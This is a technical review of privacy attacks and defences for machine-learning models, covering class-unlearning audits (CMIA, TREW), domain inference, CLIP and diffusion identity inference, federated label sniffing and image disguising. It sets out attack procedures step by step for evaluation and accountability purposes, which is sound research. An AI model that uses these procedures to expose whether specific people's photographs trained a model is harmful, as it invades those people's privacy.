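People who learn that a company trained a face recogniser on their photographs may ask the company to remove the effect of those photographs from the model. If each person is a separate class, this requires class unlearning, which should make the model behave as though it had never been trained on that person.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) attributes much of the demand for unlearning to privacy laws, namely the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) lists other uses, such as reducing bias and repairing a model after someone has tampered with its training data.

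The surest way to delete a class is to train a leave-one-class-out model, which unlearning papers call the retrained model. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so most methods adjust the existing one instead. In the experiments of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, unlearning took 10 to 25 passes through the data, compared with at least 101 for training from scratch. The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues training on the remaining classes only. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the deleted data. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to imitate the original on everything except the deleted data.

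These shortcuts can leave traces of the deleted class. An attacker who finds such traces in a police recogniser learns that a person was once in its training set, and perhaps that the person asked to be removed.

### Why zero accuracy is a weak test

Developers usually check that an unlearned network no longer outputs the deleted label and still classifies the other classes well. A network can pass both checks with hardly any change. The final layer's score for each label, called a logit, includes a fixed number called the bias. If the developer subtracts a million from the bias for "automobile", the network never outputs that label again, although everything it learned about automobiles remains in its weights.

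*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that accuracy can't distinguish real removal of a class from a shortcut in the final layer. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) treats the final layer's bias as one indicator of such a shortcut. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden features of unlearned networks and recovered nearly the original accuracy on the deleted data.

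### The Class Membership Inference Attack

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed their Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA) to find traces in a network's outputs. (The 2025 thesis calls it MIA-NN.) They describe the attacker's task as a game:

1. The referee trains a network on all classes and makes it unlearn class c.
2. The referee trains a second network from scratch without c.
3. The referee flips a fair coin and gives the attacker one of the two networks, along with the name of c.
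4. The attacker guesses whether the network ever trained on c.

Neither network should give the label c, so the attacker looks at what happens to pictures of c instead. A network trained without automobiles labels most of them as trucks, the most similar class it knows. CMIA checks whether the suspect network does the same:

1. Choose a remaining label, such as truck. Record its logit for test images from all the remaining classes.
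2. Fit a classifier that uses this one number to separate trucks from everything else. In practice this comes close to choosing a cut-off.
3. Count the share of automobile images that the classifier accepts as trucks.
4. Repeat this for every remaining label on reference models trained without automobiles, and average the results over those models. The label with the highest share is the nearest class.
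5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for the nearest class on the suspect network, with a classifier fitted to that network's own logits. Compare the share with the one from the reference models.

In the main experiments, the attacker has the training images of the remaining classes and uses them to train three reference models. The table gives the shares for ResNet-18 networks.

| Network | MNIST: 8s that pass for 3s | CIFAR-10: automobiles that pass for trucks | CIFAR-100: beavers that pass for shrews |
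|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 74.6% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| TREW | 71.3% | 83.6% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.7% | 76.7% | 56.8% |
| SCAR | 44.3% | 56.1% | 44.8% |
| Random labels | 46.1% | 35.2% | 11.1% |
| SCRUB | 8.1% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| SalUn | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The paper calls these figures "CMIA accuracy", but they are not the attacker's success rate. The leakage is the gap between an unlearned network's figure and the retrained network's, so SalUn's 6.5% on automobiles is the worst result in its column. A figure well above the retrained network's 90.1% would also reveal the deletion.

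The paper doesn't report how often an attacker would win the game, but its standard deviations allow a rough estimate. The automobile figure varied by about 1 point between retrained networks and 4 points between SalUn networks. With a gap of 84 points, the attacker would practically always be right. TREW, the paper's own method, has a gap of only 6.5 points, but its figure varied by only 1.5 points. If the figures follow bell curves, an attacker using a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misjudge only about 1% of networks. For the digits and the beavers, where TREW's gap is about 3.4 points, the attacker would misjudge about one in eight. These estimates are unreliable because they are based on only three networks of each kind, but they suggest that an attacker can win even when the gap is small.

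The researchers also tested an attacker with less access, who could see the target model's output probabilities but not its weights. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into two separate parts, one to train the target model and one for the attacker to train a single reference model. The reference model classified 83.1% of automobiles as trucks. The target model did so for 66.8% after fine-tuning, 9.4% after SCRUB and 2.1% after SalUn, so the attack still works easily against these weaker methods. After TREW, the figure was 86.1%, slightly above the reference. With only one reference model, there is no way to tell whether the 3-point difference is a trace of the deletion or chance.

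This attacker does not need the original network. By contrast, *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on single records that compares a model's outputs before and after the deletion, so an outsider would have to query both versions to run it.

CMIA needs at least one reference model trained without the class. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid this in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) by splitting the deleted images into random halves and measuring how strongly the network's outputs for the halves depend on each other. The dependence is greater for images in the training set. However, they designed the test for random subsets of the data. Images from a single class resemble each other anyway, so the test would probably need changes before it could check a deleted class.

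### When a flat histogram suggests past training

CMIA reverses the logic of Sharma and Chen's attack, which treats a tall bar in the label histogram as a sign of training. A network that never trained on automobiles should have a tall bar over "truck". If that bar is missing, the network may have trained on automobiles and then unlearned them.

This is an inference, because CMIA measures the logit of one label and nobody has published Fano factors for these networks. After unlearning automobiles, the CIFAR-10 network labeled 70% of them as trucks. Its normalised concentration would be between 0.44 and 0.53, depending on how it labeled the other 30%, compared with 0.77 for the network trained without automobiles. The histogram is flatter after unlearning, as expected.

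A low CMIA figure doesn't guarantee a flat histogram. After SalUn, the network labels few automobiles as trucks, but it could give nearly all of them the same other label. In plots of the network's internal representations, the automobiles still form a separate cluster, which could lie entirely within the region of one wrong label. The L2UL method instead scatters the automobiles among several other classes, which is more likely to flatten the histogram.

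A histogram can also be flat without any deletion, because the class may resemble several classes in the training set, or none. The attacker therefore needs to know what the histogram looks like on a network trained on the same other classes but never on this one. Without that knowledge, the attacker would naturally interpret a flat histogram as Sharma and Chen do, which would be wrong for a deleted class.

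*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also treats uncertain outputs as a sign of deletion, but its method starts from the labels and needs no pictures of the class. For each label, the attacker searches for an artificial input that maximizes the network's confidence in that label. An attacker with the weights can calculate how to improve the input at each step. An attacker without the weights starts from random images, keeps those with the highest confidence, and combines and alters them over many generations. If even the best input for a label produces low confidence, the attacker concludes that the owner deleted the class.

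When one class was missing, this attack correctly classified about 98.5% of labels as deleted or not deleted with access to the model's weights, and about 78% without it. Zheng and colleagues compare the 78% with a 50% baseline, but only one label in ten was deleted, so always answering "not deleted" would score 90%. Naming one label at random as deleted would score 82% on average. The attack is therefore not yet convincing without access to the weights.

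The attack also flags networks retrained from scratch, and with access to the weights it was right about almost every label of those networks. It detects labels that a network cannot use, whether or not the network ever trained on the class. This may reveal that the owner removed something, but it would not help in the CMIA game, where both networks lack a working label for c.

### Making an unlearned network imitate a retrained one

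Tilted REWeighting (TREW) tries to restore the missing pull towards similar classes. It starts from the original network's probabilities p for a picture of the deleted class c. It removes c and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

r(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(c))

Here y is any remaining label. These are exactly the probabilities that the network would give if the developer had only lowered the bias for c. Retrained networks favour the most similar classes more strongly, so TREW tilts the probabilities:

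q(y) = r(y) e^(βs_y) / Σ r(j) e^(βs_j)

The sum runs over all remaining labels j, and s_y measures how similar class y is to the deleted class. TREW calculates this similarity from the original network's final-layer weights. The number β sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0, q equals r, and a larger β moves more probability to the similar classes.

Suppose the original network gives a picture a probability of 0.90 for automobile, 0.06 for truck and 0.04 for ship. Removing automobile and rescaling gives 0.60 for truck and 0.40 for ship. At the researchers' usual setting of β = 10, the tilt gives truck about 1.4 times the weight of an average other label. If ship gets that average weight, the probabilities become about 0.68 for truck and 0.32 for ship.

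The network then trains for ten more passes, with q as the target for pictures of the deleted class and the correct label as the target for all others. *Countering Relearning with Perception Revising Unlearning* had already proposed giving deleted pictures new labels that shift them towards the remaining classes.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that q is the closest distribution to the original probabilities among all those that give c no probability and have a chosen average similarity to c. They also prove that, if the retrained network favours classes similar to c more than r does, any tilt up to the best value of β (and somewhat beyond it) brings q closer to that network's output than rescaling alone does. But an owner can't calculate the best value without retraining a network, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

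In tests on automobiles, β had a large effect:

| β | Automobiles that pass for trucks | Accuracy on remaining classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2% | 94.35% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 94.37% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 94.28% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 93.78% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 77.67% |
| Retrained network | 90.1% | 94.58% |

The researchers chose β = 10 for all their main experiments as the best balance between privacy and accuracy. They describe β = 20 as even more robust, but by their own definition of leakage it is slightly worse, because 98.6% is further from 90.1% than 82.1% is. Here, β = 15 comes closest to 90.1%, but it lowers accuracy by half a point.

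Averages over several classes can hide such misses, because figures that are too high for some classes can cancel out figures that are too low for others. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average was 95.8% for TREW and 95.3% for retrained networks, but for automobiles TREW was 6.5 points too low. An attacker interested in one class can use that class's gap.

### Other tests of the same deletions

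TREW's target is closely related to what CMIA measures, so TREW should do well on CMIA. The researchers also used U-LiRA, a version of the Likelihood-Ratio Attack for unlearned models. They retrained three networks without the class, made three others unlearn it, and trained the attack to tell from a single prediction which kind of network had produced it. An accuracy of 50% would mean the two kinds are indistinguishable.

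The attack was right 71.1% of the time against TREW, so some leakage remains. It was right slightly less often, 67.7% of the time, against a variant of TREW that needs less compute because it updates only two randomly chosen layers. Against SalUn, it was right 97.5% of the time. SCRUB did surprisingly well on this test, at 71.9%, nearly as good as TREW, although it ranks close to the bottom under CMIA.

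An attacker with a whole class of pictures could do better than 71.1% by combining the predictions for several of them. If the errors on different pictures were independent, a majority vote over 25 pictures would identify the kind of network about 99% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since all the pictures go through the same network. However, this attacker has to know which unlearning method the owner used and train networks with it.

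Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call CMIA "heuristic" and recommend it as a complement to other measures. CMIA follows one label, so a network could match the retrained network on trucks and still differ from it on ships. Two later studies, neither of which tested TREW, looked for traces inside the network instead.

Dehghani and colleagues tested whether someone who has an unlearned network's weights, but no images, can restore the deleted class. They generate random inputs for the final layer, treat those that the layer is least sure about as examples of the deleted class, and retrain only that layer. After this attack, networks that had unlearned a CIFAR-10 class with SalUn recognised 81% of its test images on average. Networks that had used SCRUB recognised 33%, the same as networks that had never trained on the class. Recovering part of a class therefore doesn't prove that the network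 once trained on it. SCRUB again does well on CIFAR-10, but it does worse on CIFAR-100, where the attack recovered 75%, compared with 47% for networks that had never trained on the class.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, reached a different conclusion about SCRUB. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks without the deleted class and measured how similarly pairs of them represented images of that class internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs scored from about 0.78 to 0.84. They also tested seven unlearning methods, and the resulting networks all scored below this range when compared with the retrained ones, even though most of the methods had brought accuracy on the deleted class to zero or nearly zero. SCRUB made the original network less similar to the retrained networks, lowering its average score from 0.58 to 0.52.

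The results may disagree partly because each group ran SCRUB with its own settings, producing different networks. But the tests also measure different things. Yong and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs while their internal representations differ. An attacker who can only submit pictures, as in the black-box version of CMIA, could never detect that difference. Passing the internal test does not prove that a class was fully deleted either, because a score inside the retrained range means only that this measure found no trace of it.

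## Variants for unnamed models, image–text models and federated training

All the tests so far start from a candidate class. Someone who finds a classifier with numbered outputs and no documentation may have no candidate, because they don't know whether it sorts faces, clothing or X-rays. Keke Chen, one of the two researchers behind the 2019 attack, later worked on this problem with Yuechun Gu. They call it domain inference, where the domain is the general kind of data a model handles.

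Other attacks depend on knowing the model's domain. In model inversion, for example, the attacker tries to reconstruct training pictures from the model's outputs, which works much better when starting from pictures in the same domain. An owner might therefore hope to block such attacks by removing every meaningful name from the model's interface.

### Ranking whole datasets

Gu and Chen, in *GAN-Based Domain Inference Attack* (2023), proposed a way to rank candidate datasets by how much they resemble the hidden training data. For each dataset, the attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. The target model is allowed to influence this training, and it tends to disturb it less if the dataset resembles its own training data. The attacker measures the disturbance by comparing the sets of pictures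 that the GANs produce.

This method works poorly if only a few classes in a dataset resemble the target's. It also needs one query per picture in each pass through the data, which can add up to millions of queries that the owner may notice.

### Searching class by class

Gu and Chen (2023), in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack*, replaced the ranking with a search through individual classes. The attacker needs to know the picture size and the number of outputs, and must be able to see confidence vectors. The search has six steps:

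1. Arrange a large stock of labeled pictures in a tree. In the experiments, the root branches into public image collections, and each collection branches into its classes. All branches from the same point start with equal probabilities.
2. Walk from the root to a class, choosing each branch at random according to its probability, and draw a picture from that class.
3. Submit the picture and compute the normalised entropy of the confidence vector.
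4. If the entropy is 0.83 or less, count the picture as recognised and raise the probability of its class. Otherwise lower it. The other classes in the same collection share the opposite change equally.
5. Make the same adjustment, with a smaller step, to the collection that contains the class.
6. After 1000 pictures, stop if their average entropy is 0.83 or less. Otherwise start another round with the new probabilities.

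For a vector v with m labels, the normalised entropy is

H = −Σvᵢ log₂ vᵢ / log₂ m

It runs from 0 (all the probability on one label) to 1 (an even spread).

Suppose the tree has seven collections and 60 classes, eight of them handwritten digits from MNIST. With the root, that makes 68 nodes. A walk reaches MNIST with probability 1/7 and then the digit 3 with probability 1/8, so the probability of drawing a 3 is 1.8%. The model gives the picture probabilities of 0.70 for one label, 0.10 for another and 0.025 for each of the other eight. The normalised entropy is 0.53, so the picture counts as recognised.

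Gu and Chen set the step to a node's level in the tree divided by the number of nodes. Classes are on level 3, so the 3s gain 3/68 and rise from 12.5% to 16.9%, while the other seven digits fall to 11.9% each. Collections are on level 2, so MNIST gains 2/68 and rises from 14.3% to 17.2%, while the other six collections fall to 13.8% each. The overall probability of drawing a 3 is now 2.9%. The other digits have also become more likely, at 2.0% each, although the model has not yet labeled a picture of any of them. The tree lets the attacker use a result for one class as weak evidence about related classes.

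If the model had not recognised the picture, the overall probability for 3s would have dropped from 1.8% to 0.9%. Three such results in a row would take the 12.5% below zero, and the published algorithm has no step to prevent this, so anyone reproducing the attack would have to set a minimum. The algorithm does have a rebalancing step for probabilities that grow too large. When one branch becomes more probable than all its siblings together, this step shares the excess among them. Without it, the search often got stuck on a few branches that had gained an early lead.

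### What counts as recognition

A threshold of 0.83 is lenient. If a ten-label model spreads its remaining probability evenly, a picture counts as recognised when the top label gets only about 44%. The equivalent figure is about 74% for two labels and 25% for a thousand, although dividing by log₂ m is meant to make one threshold suitable for any number of labels. All the models in the experiments had ten labels.

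The method also relies on a model spreading its probability fairly evenly when it doesn't recognise a picture. Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions drift towards the training set's label frequencies partly supports this, but those frequencies are even only if the classes have similar sizes. If one of ten classes supplied half the training pictures and the other nine split the rest equally, the label frequencies would have a normalised entropy of 0.78. A model whose predictions had drifted all the way to those frequencies would then appear to recognise everything, and the search would stop after one round.

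### Results on five mixtures

Gu and Chen took seventy classes from seven collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They built five target datasets, each with ten classes drawn at random, and trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset. One dataset contained four digit classes from MNIST, three people and three other classes. The networks were between 91% and 95% accurate.

Before attacking a network, the researchers removed its ten classes from the attacker's tree, so the search could find only classes similar to those the network had trained on. In a class-membership test, every class the search promoted would count as a false positive. Model inversion can use pictures of similar classes, so the tendency to confuse an untrained class with its neighbour helps the attacker. But a high probability at the end of the search is not evidence that the owner trained on that particular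 class. An attacker would need a separate test to find that out.

The search converged after about 40 rounds, or 40,000 queries. By Gu and Chen's counts, the GAN method went through about 240,000 pictures between 50 and 100 times, which makes 12 to 24 million queries. That is 240 to 600 times as many as the 40,000 to 50,000 for the search, although Gu and Chen report a factor of 100.

To judge the quality of the pictures the search found, the researchers started model inversion from the average of those pictures and counted how often the target network gave a reconstructed picture the intended label. By this measure, the pictures from the search worked 20% better than those from the GAN method. This is probably a relative improvement of about five percentage points. The paper plots the result for each mixture without stating the values, and the plot's scale runs only from 20% to 40%, so a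 gain of 20 points would cover its full range.

This measure favours the attacker, because model inversion adjusts a picture until the target network assigns it the right label, and the result is then scored with the same network. Using a second network trained on the same classes would have been a better test. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.83 by comparing five values on the same mixtures used for the evaluation. A real attacker could not do that, although the fact that one value suited all five mixtures is somewhat reassuring.

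A later version, *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025), added LDI, a simpler attack based on hypothesis testing. The adaptive search converged faster and needed fewer queries than any other method in the comparison.

### Asking a model for a person's name

An ordinary face recogniser with numbered outputs can show an attacker only that fifty photographs share a label. Some models can do more because they learned from pictures and text together. CLIP, introduced by OpenAI in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on captioned pictures from the internet makes the lists for a picture and its caption similar. A user can then write any set of captions and see which one fits a new picture best. The captions work as labels and can include people's names.

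Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, used this to find out whether a person was in the training data. Their Identity Inference Attack (IDIA) needs photographs of the person and the person's name:

1. Collect up to 30 photographs, and put the real name in a list of 1000 possible names.
2. Write 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X" or "X at a gala", and fill in each name in turn.
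3. For each template, let the model choose the best-fitting name for every photograph, and note the name that it chooses most often.
4. Conclude that the person was in the training data if that name is the right one for at least one template.

The attacker does not need the weights, or a copy of any photograph that the developer used.

Predicting the correct name is much better evidence of membership than repeatedly predicting the same unnamed label, which may belong to a lookalike. If CLIP was trained on the lookalike but not the candidate, it might label the candidate's photographs just as consistently, but with the lookalike's name, or with another wrong name if the lookalike's was not on the list. The attack would then correctly answer "absent". A model that has never seen a face paired with its name has little basis for choosing the right one except cues such as sex, age and apparent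 origin.

Hintersdorf and colleagues calculate that a false positive is extremely unlikely, because the chance of picking the right name at random is 1/1000 for one photograph and (1/1000)ᵏ for k photographs. This assumes that the model's predictions for different photographs are independent. But the photographs show the same face, so a model that wrongly associates the face with some name will probably repeat the error. The chance that this name is the right one is about 1 in 1000 for each template, however many photographs are used. With 21 templates, the total chance of a false positive could reach 2.1%, or about twice that if the model can exclude half the names by sex. Using more names or requiring the right answer for several templates would lower the risk.

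### How often the identity test is right

Hintersdorf and colleagues ran the attack on two groups of CLIP models. Three had been trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures. The researchers trained the others on Conceptual Captions, which has 2.8 million pictures with captions that replace people's names with general words such as "actor". They added captioned photographs of 100 actors and kept another 100 actors out.

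| Training data | People included | People left out | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 144, each named in fewer than 300 captions | 8 | over 69% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions | 100, each with 75 added pictures | 100 | over 95% | under 1.8% |

The zero in the first row is based on only eight people. With eight correct answers out of eight, the highest plausible false positive rate is 31%, by the same formula used for larger samples. The sample is small because the researchers had trouble finding people who were not in LAION-400M. All 507 well-known actors they first checked were in it, so they searched by hand for 18 European performers who were less likely to appear, and ten of those were in it too.

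The second row is more convincing. Both groups are actors from the same source, a much fairer comparison than digits against clothing, and the false positive rate roughly matches the calculation with 21 templates. The comparison is still not quite a paired test, since the researchers did not swap the two groups and retrain.

They also trained models with fewer pictures of each person. With ten pictures of a person among 2.8 million, the attack detected about two people in three. With a single picture, it still detected 24.9% of people in one of the models. In the largest LAION model, it detected three people in five when 25 to 50 of the 400 million pictures showed the person. Having more than about 20 photographs helped the attacker little.

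The list of names is a weakness in the design. The researchers made up the alternatives by combining common American first names and surnames, so the real name was usually the only one that belonged to an actor. A model trained on many red-carpet photographs captioned with this name might select it for any glamorous portrait, without having learned the face. The answer "present" would still be correct in these experiments, but the attack could wrongly flag a stranger who shares an actor's name. Using the names of other people in the training data as alternatives would show how much the model relies on the face.

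A negative result is weaker evidence, because a developer may have trained on someone's photographs without any caption naming the person. The model could not then have learned from those photographs which name goes with the face. The attack tests for a face and a name together, whereas a class-membership attack on a face recogniser needs only the face.

Two later papers on image–text models apply membership inference to single pictures instead of people. In *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the attacker has a picture without its caption and compares the model's responses to the picture and to a corrupted copy. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) tests pictures without access to the model's weights.

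### Identity inference on image generators

A diffusion model produces pictures instead of labels. During training, a developer adds noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. Afterwards, it can gradually turn pure noise into a new picture. An attacker has no predicted labels to count, so they have to look at how well the model restores photographs of the candidate.

Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, cover parts of each face, add noise and let the model restore the picture step by step. At every step they measure the error, meaning the distance between the original and the restored picture. They compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the errors for each photograph, average both over all photographs of the person, and combine them into a score:

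S = e^−(μ + σ)

A score S of 0.5 or more counts as evidence that the person was in the training data. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean error of 0.4 gives an S of 0.61 ("present"), and a mean error of 0.7 gives 0.45 ("absent"). The distance grows with the number of pixels, so the same cut-off would not suit pictures of a different size. Photographs with plain backgrounds may also be easier to restore whether or not the model trained on the person.

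With eight photographs per person, the attack correctly judged whether people were in the training set for 92% of those in Labeled Faces in the Wild and 78% of those in CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity faces. These figures are for latent diffusion models, which work on compressed versions of pictures. Results for two other kinds of diffusion model were between 73% and 85%. For one of these, DDIM, the paper's text describes results only slightly better than guessing, but its table gives 82% and 73%.

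The 78% may be no better than always answering "present". The researchers put 8,000 of the 10,177 people in CelebA in the training set, so that answer would have been right 79% of the time if they tested people in the same proportion. They do not report the proportion they tested or the false positive rate.

It is also unclear whether the attack works on new photographs of people in the training set. The paper describes the split in one place as by picture, which would allow photographs of the same person on both sides, and in another as by person. If the split was by person, all the photographs of a trained person were in the training set, so the attack only had to recognise pictures the model had been trained on. That is much easier than recognising a person from new photographs, which is the task for an attacker who doesn't know which photographs the developer collected.

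The attack requires the model's weights, so outsiders can run it only on models they can download. Vora and colleagues list an attack that doesn't need the weights as a goal for future work.

### Tests for people whose photographs were used

Vora and colleagues present identity inference as a way for people to hold developers to account rather than as an attack, and Hintersdorf and colleagues make a similar case for IDIA. Anyone with photographs of themselves could find out whether a company had trained on their face without consent, and then ask it to delete the data.

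European law gives people the right to request a copy of the personal data that a company processes. Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that this helps much with collections of millions of pictures, because a company would have to search the collection for one person's face and have somebody check the matches. They knew of no one who had made such a request. Testing the finished model requires nothing from the company except access to the model. In related cases, several countries fined Clearview AI for collecting faces from the internet, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete models that it had trained on users' photographs without their specific consent.

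Hintersdorf and colleagues also suggest that the results could serve as evidence in court. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the people who run the test were in the training data. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1.8%, a positive result is right about 85% of the time if one in ten of them was, but only about 35% of the time if one in a hundred was. Famous people are nearly always in large internet collections, so they learn little from a positive result. Private individuals could learn more, but the researchers left them out of the experiments to protect their privacy, and nobody knows whether the error rates are the same for them.

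Someone who has not yet posted photos online could get a firmer result by adapting the random-choice test that Zhang and colleagues describe. They would pick a name at random from a list of 1000 equally plausible invented names, publish their photos under it, and later run IDIA with the whole list and one template chosen in advance. A model that never trained on those captions would have a 1 in 1000 chance of picking the right name.

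People could also use the test to check whether a company has removed them from a model. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) uses IDIA to evaluate a method for removing people from CLIP. One version of the method retrains the text encoder to treat a person's name as "a person". The attack should then fail, but the image encoder is unchanged and keeps anything it learned about the face. A negative result after a deletion request therefore shows only that the model no longer links the face to the name, and the person may have asked for more than that.

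### Detecting a label during federated training

In federated training, participants such as hospitals or phone owners train a model together without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each trains it on their own data and returns the changes to the weights, and the server combines these changes into a new model for the next round. A technique called secure aggregation prevents even the server from reading any single participant's changes.

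In federated training, all participants receive the combined model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning*, describe an attack called Class Sniffing, in which one participant uses this model to try to detect whether any of the others used a particular label in a given round. Detecting a rare disease, for example, might let the attacker work out which hospital took part.

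The attack looks at the weights that lead into one label of the final layer. With the usual training method, a single picture changes each of these weights by

η(y − p)h

where η is the learning rate, p is the probability that the network gives to the label, and h is the number that arrives from the previous layer. The value of y is 1 if the picture has this label and 0 if it has another. Since h is normally zero or positive, pictures with the label push the weights up and all other pictures push them down. If p is 0.1, the push upwards is nine times as strong as the push downwards. Wang and colleagues measured average changes of about +3.00 and −0.25 on MNIST.

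Lookalikes cause much less trouble here than in a class-membership attack, because this attack depends on the label that a participant assigned, whatever the picture looks like. If the network gives a picture of a truck a substantial probability of being an automobile, the picture's label is still "truck", so it lowers the weights for "automobile", and more strongly than a picture of a frog would.

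To interpret a change, the attacker needs to know what it would be if nobody had the label. They train copies of the current model on their own pictures of each other label, average the resulting decreases, and multiply by the number of labels that the selected participants hold in total. They have to estimate this number. Suppose the server selects ten participants with four main labels each, which makes 40. If x of them have the label in question, the changes add up to roughly

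3.00x − 0.25(40 − x) = 3.25x − 10

The sum is −10 if no participant has the label, −6.75 if one does, −3.5 if two do and still slightly below zero if three do. The attacker therefore has to compare the change with −10 rather than just check whether the weights went up.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on digits, objects, facial expressions and skin lesions, with 100 participants, ten of them selected per round. Over 100 rounds, its accuracy was between 92% and 99% for each label and about 96% on average.

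A high success rate was easy to achieve in this test because the labels were almost never absent. Each participant had three, four or five main labels, chosen at random from ten. On average, a participant lacks a given label 60% of the time, so the probability that all ten selected participants lack it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Always answering "present" would have been right more than 99% of the time. Participants also had a few pictures with other labels, which made true absences even rarer. The success rate therefore gives almost no information about how often the attack would report a label that nobody had used.

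There is better evidence that the changes in the weights carry information. In a second attack, Quantity Inference, the attacker estimates how many of the selected participants have the label. In the simplified example, this means finding x from the value of 3.25x − 10. Wang and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was off by at most one participant, and 91% to 100% of the estimates were correct. With ten labels, always guessing four participants would have succeeded about 67% of the time, so the attacker clearly learned something. To measure false alarms for Class Sniffing, a tester would have to withhold a label from every participant in about half the rounds.

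## Defences and what each one protects

Sharma and Chen devised the class-membership attack to test image disguising, which transforms training images with a secret key so that people can't read them but a network can still learn from them.

### How image disguising works

The owner prepares the images in five steps:

1. Cut each image into equal blocks. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels gives 256 blocks of 2 × 2.
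2. Optionally shuffle the blocks, using the same secret order for every image.
3. Optionally add noise, a random number between 0 and some maximum for each pixel, drawn afresh for each image.
4. Multiply each block by a secret random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the columns of the block without changing the distances between them. Each position has its own matrix, which stays the same for all images.
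5. Upload the results, with numbers in place of the class names, and train an ordinary network on them.

Suppose a 2 × 2 block X has the brightness values 100 and 50 in its top row and 50 and 200 in its bottom row. With a semicolon between the rows, the calculation without noise is

R = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

X = [100, 50; 50, 200]

RX = [20, −130; 110, 160]

The top left value, for example, is 0.6 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = 20. The new values look nothing like the old ones, but the two columns are still about 158 apart. Sharma and Chen don't have a theory of why networks learn so well from such blocks, but preserved distances are probably part of the reason.

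A completely black block stays black, because any matrix times zero is zero. In pictures of handwritten digits, which are mostly background, this could leave the outline of the digit visible. The noise in step 3 prevents this.

Sharma and Chen disguised the digits using blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, shuffling and strong noise. For objects and faces they used 2 × 2 blocks and less noise, and didn't shuffle, because shuffling considerably lowered accuracy on objects. Disguising the images reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.3% to 90.6% on the faces, so both networks made over 60% more errors. Accuracy on the digits hardly changed.

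The class-membership attack then failed. The Fano factors of trained and untrained classes differed only slightly, with a p-value above 0.5.

A high p-value is weak evidence that two groups are the same, especially when the groups are small. If the researchers used a t-test on ten trained and ten untrained classes, a p-value of 0.5 would be compatible with a true gap of about 1.25 standard deviations. With a gap that large, an attacker using the best cut-off would be right about 73% of the time.

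### The attacker had only undisguised pictures

Sharma and Chen tested the disguised network with ordinary pictures, arguing that an attacker without the key can't produce any others. The network treats an ordinary photograph of someone in its training set like a photograph of a stranger. The experiment therefore shows that the attack fails without valid inputs, but not that the network no longer reveals its classes.

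With valid inputs, the label histogram should become informative again. The disguised CIFAR-10 network labels 89.3% of new images correctly if the owner disguises them with the same key. The formula for one tall bar and evenly spread errors gives a typical trained class a normalised concentration of about 0.78, compared with 0.86 for the unprotected network, so the attacker would lose very little.

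An attacker may not need to steal the key. Suppose a company controls a door with a face recogniser that takes disguised pictures. The camera's software disguises each picture and sends it to the cloud, which returns a number. The cloud provider can't submit a usable photograph, but anyone who can hold a photograph up to the camera and learn the result can run the attack, because the company's own software disguises the picture for them. The defence therefore protects the owner from the provider only if the provider has no accomplice at the door, and it doesn't protect the owner from people who use the service.

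The provider also sees how many training images have each number. If an owner disguised the twelve people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, about a third of the images would have the same label. A provider who guessed the source of the photographs would know that this label stood for George W. Bush.

The results of two later experiments also depend on the attacker having no way to produce valid inputs. In their work on domain inference, Gu and Chen found that disguising made their GAN-based attack much less effective but reduced the classifier's accuracy by around 5%. They also tested the adaptive search against disguising and against NeuraCrypt, which passes images through a secret encoder network before training. Both defences weakened the search considerably and reduced the classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, but Gu and Chen left the attacker's pictures unencoded.

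### How well the key holds up

Sharma and Chen assume that the attacker never sees an original image together with its disguised version. They argue that guessing the key is hopeless, because there are about 2¹²⁸ possible matrices for a 4 × 4 block of 32-bit numbers.

But an attacker doesn't need the exact matrix. A 2 × 2 orthogonal matrix is either a rotation or a reflection, and a single angle determines it. Trying every whole degree for both types gives 720 candidates, one of which is within half a degree of the right answer. The scheme is secure only if the attacker can't check one position at a time.

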